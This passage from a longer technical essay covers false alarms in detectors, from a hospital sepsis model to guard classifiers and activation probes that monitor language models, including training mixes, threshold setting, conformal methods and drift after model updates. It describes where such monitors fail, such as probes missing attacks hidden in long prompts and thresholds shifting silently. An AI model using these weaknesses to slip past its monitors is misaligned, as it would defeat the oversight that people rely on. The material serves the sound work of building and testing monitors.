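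The number of false alarms also depends on whether one counts hospitalisations or individual predictions. The model issues a new score every 15 minutes, and most scores do not come shortly before sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the unadapted second version on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Counting each hospitalisation once, they found a precision of 14.5%, or six false alerts per true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts per true one, and AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

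Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In the same study, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm can suppress the alert that should come just before sepsis.

An Epic spokesperson told healthcare reporter Anuja Vaidya that a meta-analysis critical of the company's tools had mostly covered first-generation models, and that Epic advises customers to validate models locally. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

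### Why a false-alarm rate rarely reveals its cause

Records of deployed systems can show how many alarms staff receive, how many are true, and whether either number changes over time. They are the only direct evidence of the burden on staff, but different causes can produce the same figures. A precision of 8% could come from a rare event, an uncorrected offset, a poor ranking or an event definition that excludes borderline cases.

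Checking alarms at different scores can narrow this down. If most high-scoring alarms are true and most low-scoring ones are false, a higher threshold would remove many false alarms while losing few true ones. If precision is about the same at every score, the detector cannot rank the cases it flags, and changing the threshold will not help. Neither pattern shows whether the training mix was responsible. Measuring missed cases also requires a labelled sample of the cases that the detector did not flag.

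The response to an alarm can also change the data. A doctor who gives antibiotics after an alert may prevent the sepsis that would have made the alert correct, and a user may rephrase a post after a platform removes it. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the first problem because the model at their hospitals ran without showing its scores to staff.

Running detectors silently would also allow a proper test of the training mix. After the four health systems in the 2026 study switched to the second version of Epic's model, the first version kept scoring the same patients in the background. A developer could similarly run two detectors on the same cases, differing only in the positive fraction used in training, set both to the same FPR on known negatives, and compare how many events each catches. Among the deployed systems, Google's trials of different values of $r$ come closest to this test, but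 they measured the accuracy of click predictions, not false alarms.

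## Training mix in monitors of language models

Developers who monitor language models have even fewer positive examples than hospitals and online platforms. They often want to detect behaviour that they have seen only a few times, or never outside a test. They therefore write or generate many of their training examples, and they choose what fraction of the training set is positive.

Two kinds of learned monitor are common. A guard classifier is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to label text as harmful or harmless. An activation probe is much smaller. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token at each layer by a list of numbers, its activations. The simplest probe averages these over all tokens and computes a log-odds score

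$$\eta = \theta^\top \bar{a} + c,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $c$ is a constant. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost no cost. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that it needs about a millionth of the computation of a monitor built from a medium-sized language model.

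Such a probe is a logistic regression, so the theory of the logit offset applies to it. But it can have thousands of features, such as the 8,192 activations per token at each layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. When there are fewer training examples than features, the classes are almost always perfectly separable. The size of the offset then also depends on the penalty on large weights and on when training stops, as it does in networks that fit every training case.

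### What the training sets contain

Many training sets are close to balanced. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes a guard classifier trained on 6,000 harmless prompts and 4,950 harmful ones, a ratio chosen to prevent bias towards one class. If one live prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the formula gives an offset of 6.7. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,969 attack prompts and 1,206 harmless ones for a Google DeepMind probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. That set is 62% positive, which gives an offset of 7.4 at the same base rate. The true fraction may be lower, because the paper says training also included harmless security prompts, which this count omits.

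Subtracting these offsets would give correct probabilities only if the training cases had been sampled from live traffic according to their labels alone. The usual components of the training mix each violate this condition in a different way.

Written or synthetic positives violate the condition that positives look the same in training as in use. *SafeThinker* uses harmful prompts from one research collection and harmless ones from two general collections of instructions and conversations. A classifier can reduce its training loss by recognising the style of each collection, but this does not help it classify live prompts. Adjusting the scores by a constant cannot correct for their dependence on the wrong features.

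When developers oversample hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble positives, sampling no longer depends on the label alone. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a request to explain how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Suppose a stream of 100,000 prompts has 100 attacks, 500 harmless security questions that look just like them, and 99,400 prompts on other subjects. The developer trains on all the attacks, 50 security questions and 50 other prompts. Half the training set is positive, so the label-only formula gives a log-odds offset of 6.9. But among prompts that look like security questions, attacks make up 17% of the stream and 67% of the training set, an offset of only 2.3. Subtracting 6.9 from the monitor's log-odds would therefore give these prompts a risk of 0.2% instead of the true 17%. A developer who records the sampling rates for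 both groups of negatives can correct each group separately, but hard negatives written by hand have no sampling rate.

Ordinary traffic, drawn at random, comes closest to meeting the conditions, but nobody can read all of it, so the developer may have to assume that every case is negative. At a base rate of 0.001, 1,750 random cases would include about two positives mislabeled as negative, which matters if the developer has only three known positives.

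### Many negatives for a few positives

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether a developer with only a handful of positive examples should train a probe on all the available negatives or only an equal number. They were preparing for models that misbehave rarely, or only when they predict they won't be caught.

The first task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google. The second was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, using the MASK benchmark. MASK first uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes, then puts pressure on it to say something else. The researchers trained 13 types of probe on between 1 and 150 positive examples. They trained one version of each probe on an equal number of negatives, and the other on 1,750 negatives for spam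 or 340 for honesty. They repeated the training with ten random splits of the data.

The gains from the larger set of negatives, averaged over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives, were:

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
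| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, although recall on the honesty task improved about as much with 50 to 150 positives. The last two rows show results for the email probes on text messages, where the extra negatives mostly made performance worse. A probe trained on 1,750 ordinary emails may have learned what is typical of emails rather than of honest messages in general.

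A simple calculation shows what size of gain to expect. Some of the probes compare each case with the average positive and the average negative. If individual cases vary around their class average with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two averages has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three of each, this is $0.67\,\sigma^2$. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, it is $0.33\,\sigma^2$, the same as with six of each. For a probe of this type, an unlimited supply of negatives is therefore worth about as much as doubling a balanced set. The same proportional reduction is still available at 100 positives, but by then the error is too small to affect the ranking much.

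The experiment measures the effect of adding negatives, not of lowering the positive fraction, because Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the two classes equally when training both versions of the linear probes. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counted 583 times as much as a negative. Positives therefore carried half the total weight in the loss in both versions, and the ideal offset was about the same. The theory of logistic regression predicts that an unweighted probe trained on the same 1,753 emails would have ranked emails even better, but it might have ranked them worse.

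The comparison also unintentionally changed the effective strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty setting was the same in both versions, but it is weighed against a total loss that grows with the number of examples. For a linear probe with three positives, the penalty was in effect about 290 times weaker on the imbalanced set than on the balanced one, which could explain part of the gain. Tyagi and Heimersheim also ran a comparison that chose the penalty by cross-validation, which needs additional labelled cases, but the averages in the table come from the fixed setting.

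Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had comparatively low AUROCs on the imbalanced set but often had high recall after balanced training. Their listed settings include no class weights, so the positive fraction did change for these probes. The stopping rule may explain the result. With three positives among 1,753 emails, a probe that gives every email the same score of 0.17% has an average log loss of only 0.013. Training stopped after ten passes without an improvement of at least 0.005, which could easily happen before the probe learned to recognise spam.

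The test sets were half positive, so the study provides no evidence on calibration or precision in deployment. If the extra negatives raised recall from 50% to 59.3% at a false positive rate of 1%, precision at a base rate of 0.001 would rise only from 4.8% to 5.6%.

The researchers' filtering of the spam data probably made false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. To study the model's knowledge, they asked it about each email and dropped the ones it got wrong. This removed any legitimate emails that the model misclassified as spam, which are the hard negatives that would raise false alarms.

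### Synthetic positives

A developer can also use a language model to generate more positives. In the same study, GPT-4o mini wrote new spam emails based on one to ten real ones, in batches of up to five. The program rejected any batch that contained duplicates. Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at 1% FPR by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Across all 13 types, two synthetic emails per real one worked best.

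Expanding the positives tenfold or twentyfold hurt most probes, especially when they started from very few real emails. The calculation with class averages suggests why. Suppose synthetic positives differ from real ones by $\delta$ on average, and the developer expands the set by a factor of $u$. The average positive then moves by

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{u}\right)\delta,$$

which is half of $\delta$ at a factor of two and 95% of it at twenty. The synthetic emails are variations on the same few originals, so each adds less new information than a real one would. The benefit soon runs out, while the error from their style keeps growing. Probes based on class averages did deteriorate markedly. Probes on sparse autoencoder features, which re-express the activations as a large number of features with only a few active at a time, instead kept improving even at twentyfold.

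Tyagi and Heimersheim read some of the synthetic emails and found that several were nearly alike, even though spam is a familiar subject for a language model. They doubt that a model could write varied examples of misbehaviour at the limit of its own abilities, or that anyone could check them.

Guard classifiers can show the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a small guard model with up to a million synthetic queries. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from the Vicuna demo, the model's PR-AUC rose from 0.44 without synthetic queries to 0.67 with 100,000, then fell to 0.56 with a million. On WildGuard, another public dataset, PR-AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.90 throughout.

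The quality of the synthetic queries mattered more than their number. The researchers used a language model's numerical representations of the texts to compare the synthetic queries with real validation prompts, and kept only those that were similar enough. On ToxicChat, this filtering raised PR-AUC from 0.56 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. The rise in PR-AUC shows that the filtered queries changed what the classifier learned.

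The million queries were half safe and half unsafe. Adding the first 100,000 may have changed the positive fraction of the training set, but increasing the number from 100,000 to a million would hardly have changed it further, so the fraction is an unlikely cause of the later decline. Neither Ilin and colleagues nor *SafeThinker* tested another ratio of harmful to harmless examples, so their results cannot support the choice of a balanced set.

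### Training on the whole dataset at once

A probe's training data are often small enough to fit in memory. Kramár and colleagues save the activations from one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compute each of 1,000 training steps on the complete set. Every step therefore includes every positive, so a shuffled stream and fixed-fraction batches no longer differ, and the only choice left is the composition of the dataset. They used this method because it was easier to build, and they saw at most mild overfitting.

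Even without variation between batches, results varied when the researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points. Choosing the run with the lowest validation error, instead of a typical run, reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 on average and by 0.003 in the median case. Probe design mattered more. In typical runs, the error was 0.064 for a linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. An experiment would need many runs per setting to separate the effect of batch composition from that of the starting point.

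Batches become necessary again when prompts are very long. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the activations for a full set of such prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory. For these prompts, the team drew data from each source in turn so that the mix of sources would not drift during a pass. This resembles stratified batching, except that stratified batching aims to keep the number of positives steady. Training became 22 times as expensive.

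An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of attacks hidden in long ones. Training on both short and long prompts cut the miss rate to 1.3% but raised the false positive rate on long ordinary prompts from zero to 1.2%. Reweighting the short prompts to put more positives in each batch could not have given the probe examples of long ones.

### Ordinary traffic and hard negatives

Kramár and colleagues measured false positives separately for ordinary coding prompts and for hard negatives. They tested probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to classify each request. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to improve programs step by step, designed one of the probes.

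| Monitor | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, hard negatives | FPR, hard-negative conversations | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe chosen by the researchers | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |

Every monitor was far more likely to flag a hard negative than an ordinary prompt. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how common hard negatives are, and the mix of negatives in a test set can mislead a developer as badly as the fraction of positives can. Suppose hard negatives make up 1% of the 99,900 negatives in the running example. The researchers' chosen probe would raise 692 false alarms on ordinary prompts and 67 on hard negatives, and its precision would be about 11%. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds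 would give an FPR of 3.7%, which would lead the developer to expect about 3,700 false alarms instead of 759.

In this example, ordinary prompts cause most of the false alarms because there are so many of them. The AlphaEvolve probe would raise only about 153 false alarms, for a precision of 37%, almost entirely because its false positive rate on ordinary prompts is lower.

The rates for hard negatives are also imprecise. The published percentages match a test set of about 149 hard negatives and 61 conversations, so the 6.7% rate probably represents ten prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 12%. There were over 33,000 test cases for ordinary prompts.

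They deliberately accepted more false alarms on hard negatives. Their test score weights the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as the rate on hard negatives and ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They chose the threshold using the same weights, but on validation data without hard negatives. With these weights, an ideal detector would raise an alarm when a prompt is at least ten times as likely among attacks as among ordinary prompts. At a base rate of 0.001, a prompt that just meets this threshold has about a 1% chance of being an attack. Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, that chance falls to about 0.1% if attacks are ten times rarer.

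Training on hard negatives can lower the FPR where it is highest. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guard classifiers from Anthropic, trained on examples that a language model wrote from lists of harmful and harmless categories. Including the synthetic harmless examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, compared with training on a fixed pool of harmless text alone. This is probably because the developers set the threshold on harmless queries, so when those queries get lower scores, the threshold can fall and more attacks exceed it. The comparison changed the number and kind of negatives and the positive fraction together, so it does not show how much each contributed. In preliminary experiments, adding harmless categories that an earlier version had wrongly flagged also reduced false positives.

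A monitor that handles one kind of hard negative may still raise false alarms on another. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a linear probe whose threshold suited harmless prompts with alarming words flagged 59% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The models refused only 4% of these harmless prompts. A threshold can fail on new traffic in the same way.

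### Examples from deployment

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that were otherwise as similar as possible. The researchers also removed examples that a simple word count could classify. The low-stakes examples were therefore hard negatives. Even so, the probe relied partly on single words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

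On six other datasets, the best probe had a mean AUROC of about 0.91, but it found only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best prompted or fine-tuned language model found 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise 990 false alarms and 430 true ones per 100,000 conversations.

The researchers then continued training the probe on labelled examples, half of them high-stakes, from the same sources as four of the test sets. As few as 32 examples clearly raised AUROC, so the added training improved the ranking and did not just shift the scores. With more examples, the probe overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the language-model monitors. Training on the synthetic data first still helped with 256 real examples.

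Mixing the real examples into the synthetic set from the start worked slightly worse than training on them last, even though the researchers repeated each example five times. With 32 examples, the copies would make up only about 2% of the mixture, so training on them last probably gave them more influence.

If 1% of conversations are high-stakes, a developer would have to label about 1,600 random conversations to find 16 high-stakes examples. A balanced training set would then use only 16 of the low-stakes conversations and discard nearly 1,570. The results of Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the developer should keep these extra low-stakes examples, particularly since they come from the traffic that the probe will monitor.

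McKenzie and colleagues also plotted calibration curves for the probes trained only on synthetic data. Most lay above the diagonal, meaning the probes understated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels for the test data. The positive fraction was about one half in both training and testing, so the logit offset should have been close to zero. The error must have come from differences between the synthetic and real conversations, or from how the probes fitted their training data. It was largest on a mental-health dataset, where the probes also ranked examples poorly, and on a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test cases.

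In live use, the probe could instead overstate the risk. Suppose half of the conversations that a probe scores at 0.3 in a balanced test are high-stakes. If only 1% of live conversations are high-stakes, and each class otherwise looks the same as in the test, the true risk at that score is 1%. The probe then overstates the risk thirtyfold, although the test's calibration curve showed it understating the risk. Subtracting the logit offset of 4.6 would overcorrect, to 0.4%, because it would not correct the original understatement. Learned recalibration on labelled live conversations would correct both errors.

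## Setting alarm thresholds for monitors and keeping them valid

Developers of monitors usually have thousands of benign examples but few positives, so most set the threshold using only benign examples, for instance at the score that 1% of them exceed. The logit offset shifts the scores and this threshold equally, so developers can set the threshold without knowing the offset or the base rate.

The offset cancels only if the developer sets the threshold again after changing the training mix. In the two-Gaussian example, the balanced detector has an FPR of 1% at a threshold of about 0.92. If the developer retrains it at the natural rate and keeps that threshold, then among a million cases it catches about 50 positives instead of 750 and raises about two false alarms instead of 10,000, although its ranking is the same.

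A threshold set on benign traffic does not keep the false positive rate constant when the traffic changes. For example, if hard negatives grew from 1% to 10% of benign traffic, the false positive rate of the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose would rise from 0.76% to 1.3% at the same threshold.

The benign sample used to set the threshold must also contain no positives. If a developer takes 10,000 unread prompts from a stream with a base rate of 0.001, about ten of them are positives, and a good monitor scores several of those near the top. Suppose the developer aims for an FPR of 0.1% by setting the threshold so that ten prompts exceed it, and six of the ten are positives. Only four benign prompts are then above the threshold, so the actual FPR is about 0.04%.

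### How many benign examples a low false-positive rate needs

Suppose a monitor raises no alarms on $n$ fresh benign cases. If its true FPR were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a monitor raises no alarms on about 3,000 benign cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. With no alarms on 300 cases, we can only say it is below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases without an alarm.

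*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that the same formula gives the smallest sample from which a developer can set a threshold with 95% confidence. The strictest threshold a benign sample can supply is its highest score. With fewer than 59 independent benign cases, even that threshold cannot guarantee an FPR under 5% at this confidence. A 10% limit needs at least 29 cases. One of Gao's tests, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23. Gao set no threshold for that test and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

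Larger samples can still leave few cases where they matter. A threshold at the tenth-highest score among 10,000 benign cases has a nominal FPR of 0.1%, but its position depends on ten cases. The true FPR lies between about 0.05% and 0.17% for 95% of such samples, which is 48 to 171 false alarms a day in the running example. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true FPR is under 0.1% has to use a higher score:

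| Benign cases | Threshold at a nominal 0.1% | Range of true FPR | Threshold for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3rd-highest score | 0.02% to 0.24% | highest score |
| 10,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.05% to 0.17% | 5th-highest score |
| 100,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.08% to 0.12% | 84th-highest score |

The safety margin reduces detections, especially when the sample is small. Gao tested a monitor for high-stakes inputs that combined text features with activations. It had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives with the FPR limited to 5%. Gao had only 69 benign cases for setting the threshold and had to use the highest score among them, so the FPR on the test set was only 0.7%. The monitor might have caught more at a true FPR of 5%. A second monitor, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, had 372 benign cases, so its threshold could be set at the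 12th-highest score. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.935, but it caught 72% of positives at an FPR of 2.4%.

A monitor's AUROC can fall even when its detection improves at the chosen FPR limit. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor's activation probe to rank well at FPRs below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of positives instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The result is exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

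These sample sizes count independent cases. A thousand messages from 50 users contain less information about new users than a thousand messages from a thousand users. Monitors of agents may also check the same task many times. If each check has an FPR of 5% and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Gao therefore treats each task as one case and uses the highest score among its harmless attempts to set the threshold.

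Repeated checks also affect monitors that read an answer while a model is writing it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard that scored the answer so far after every sentence and stopped the answer if the score reached 0.5. The guard interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, but Na chose the threshold to stop harmful answers early, not to meet a strict limit on false alarms.

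### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction turns the benign sample into a rule with a mathematical guarantee. The developer first freezes the monitor, then scores $n$ benign cases that played no part in training. For a new case with score $s$, the rule computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of benign cases scoring at least } s}{n+1}$$

and raises an alarm if $p$ is no greater than the chosen limit $\alpha$. With 1,999 benign cases, nine of which score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The monitor raises an alarm at a limit of 1% but not at 0.1%. This $p$ describes the case's place among benign cases and is not the probability that the case is harmless.

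A new benign case raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$, however badly calibrated the scores are. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new benign case with any calibration case doesn't change the joint probability of the whole set. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ cases. Random draws from the same traffic are exchangeable, but synthetic and live prompts usually aren't, and neither is traffic from two different months if users' habits changed in between.

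The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so it is weaker than Gao's. A limit of 0.1% requires only 999 benign cases, since the smallest possible $p$ is then 0.001. But a threshold set from one such sample has a 37% chance of producing a true FPR above 0.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% again takes about 3,000 benign cases.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on public email datasets. A fine-tuned BERT scored each email for phishing or spam, as did Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were prompted for a probability. The researchers set conformal thresholds on 2,000 legitimate emails and ordinary thresholds on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. The target FPR was 1%, and the test set had 3,911 legitimate emails.

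| Model | Distinct scores | FPR, ordinary | FPR, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Claude's ordinary threshold missed the target by far more than chance would explain, most likely because the two rules treat ties differently. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so many emails shared the score at which the 1% cut-off fell. About 0.8% of legitimate test emails scored above that value, and 4.0% scored at or above it. A rule that flags everything at or above the 99th-percentile score includes the tied emails, while the conformal rule leaves them out. If this is right, a developer could have found the problem by counting the alarms on the validation set, without any conformal theory. For BERT, which had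 few ties, the two rules gave similar results.

Temperature scaling did not change the false positive rates of any of the three models, and a more flexible recalibration did not change them for Claude or GPT-4o. Recalibrating with an increasing function of the score cannot separate emails that have the same score or change the order of the others. Conformal thresholds have the same limitation, and Bista and colleagues point out that an ordinary threshold could match their conformal thresholds exactly if someone chose it using the test labels.

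They also varied the number of calibration emails for BERT. With 100 emails, the FPR averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation across samples was also 0.6 percentage points, so many individual thresholds produced an FPR above the 1% target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, which is reasonable for a 1% target but too few for 0.1%.

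### When the traffic changes

Exchangeability rarely holds exactly, and when it fails, the false-alarm rate can exceed a strict limit by a larger factor than a loose one. If the new benign cases differ from the calibration cases by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed limit rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \varepsilon$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 1% of benign traffic is suddenly of an entirely new kind, the distance is about 0.01. In the worst case, where the monitor flags everything new, a false-alarm rate of 1% rises to about 2%, but a rate of 0.1% rises to about 1.1%, eleven times the target.

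In the email experiment, a BERT threshold set for a 1% FPR on legitimate emails from the company Enron flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, another public collection. A GPT-4o threshold set for the same rate on SpamAssassin flagged 1.7% of the Enron emails. Claude's FPR stayed under 1% in both directions. The two sources differ in format as well as subject, since the Enron messages have no email headers.

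The gaps are larger in chatbot traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

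Sampling error cannot explain this, because a 1% threshold set on 10,000 prompts rests on about 100 cases, and its true FPR should be within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. Karne applied the same filters to both collections, but 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts had personal details replaced with markers. In the running example, a developer who expected about 1,000 false alarms a day from the WildChat threshold would get between 2,000 and 3,600.

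A threshold can fail even when new cases involve the same tasks as the cases used to set it. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied a classifier that flags an AI agent's email reply if it closely resembles the emails the agent has retrieved. For each of two language models that wrote the replies, Xiao set a separate threshold at which the classifier flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. On 192 new replies per model, it flagged 15 for one model (7.8%) and 69 for the other (36%). The four kinds of task were the same, but the wording of the requests and the format of the source emails had changed.

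Even in a fresh test, zero alarms on 192 independent replies would support only an FPR under 1.6%. These replies also weren't independent, because they came from 24 request templates. Counting templates instead of replies, zero alarms supports only an FPR under about 12%, which makes the 7.8% less surprising, but the 36% is still far above that limit. In an earlier experiment where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the classifier raised no false alarms. A random split of such data would have hidden the problem by putting the same templates in both sets.

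Gao found a similar failure on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read tool results that contain planted instructions. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new user tasks. The 100 benign calibration cases put the upper confidence bound at 8.9%. Chance alone would produce an excess this large only about 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks. False alarms can also be concentrated in one type of task. At the 5% limit, a text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall but 14% of those that used Slack, although these percentages represent only two alarms.

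*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also reports that results depend on the threshold and that no detector was best on all of its test sets. A developer choosing between monitors should therefore compare them on traffic like their own, at the FPR they intend to use.

The benign examples used in training can also move the threshold. Karne fine-tuned a guard classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, varying the kind of harmless prompt. When every harmless prompt contained a harm-related word and none was ordinary text, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score near 1. The threshold for a 1% FPR rose to 0.9995, and recall on outside benchmarks fell from 44% before fine-tuning to 18%. The logit offset cannot explain the difference, because the positive fraction was one half in every training set. Changing the threshold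 could not fix the problem because the guard had ranked ordinary prompts above many harmful ones.

### After an update of the underlying model

An activation probe depends on a language model that the probe's developer may not control. When a new version replaces that model, the same prompt produces different activations, so the old probe and threshold were not fitted to the data they receive.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 pairs of public models. They trained a linear probe on the older model to recognise harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer one. They repeated two of the comparisons on a second dataset, which gave 18 results. The FPR at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. A few examples show the range:

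| Update | FPR after ÷ before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, between two later training stages | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
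| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over many random splits of the benign prompts. In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a base rate of 0.001, that would cut precision from 3.8% to 0.5%, even though the probe caught twice as many harmful prompts. The last row is more dangerous because alarms fell, a change that a developer who watched only for complaints about false alarms might have welcomed.

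AUROC hardly moved in any of the 18 results, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have noticed nothing. The update had changed the scale of the scores, much as a new training mix does, but usually by more than a constant shift. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce each new FPR by adjusting the old benign scores' mean, or both their mean and spread. Among 63 results from the second phase, adjusting the mean alone came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 73%, and adjusting the spread as well raised this to 90%. Adjusting the mean corresponds to the intercept in learned recalibration, and adjusting the spread corresponds to the slope.

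The FPR rose most when an update turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. In the first phase, it at least doubled in seven of the eight results for such updates, and also in the one update from a base model to a newer base model. In the second phase, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions, it doubled in only two of nine results. The phases also differed in how the researchers presented prompts to the models, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned one model for only 25 steps. At the worst layer, the FPR reached 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times after training on a safety dataset, so an update meant to make a model safer can raise false alarms more than an ordinary one.

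A developer who has kept the benign prompts can correct the FPR by running them through the new model and resetting the threshold. This required no new labels and brought the FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase results. Resetting the threshold does not preserve the extra detections. For Mistral-7B, recall at the new threshold was 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update. The developer can also detect a change in the FPR by counting how many stored prompts score above the old threshold. Across the layers of the first-phase models, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 2%.

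Unlabelled live traffic is a poor substitute for the stored prompts. A developer could adjust the threshold after an update so that the same share of traffic raises alarms as before, but that share includes alarms on harmful prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests of this method, when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, the additional harmful prompts used up the fixed share of alarms and pushed the threshold too high. The FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and on one of the two datasets, recall fell to between 20% and 23%.

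Stored prompts also become outdated. Developers can use them to reset the threshold after the model changes, but if users have changed since the prompts were collected, the new threshold will have the right FPR only for the old traffic. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend collecting fresh legitimate examples after any change to the model or its prompt, and setting the threshold on those before putting the monitor back into use.

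### Scores that leave no room for a threshold

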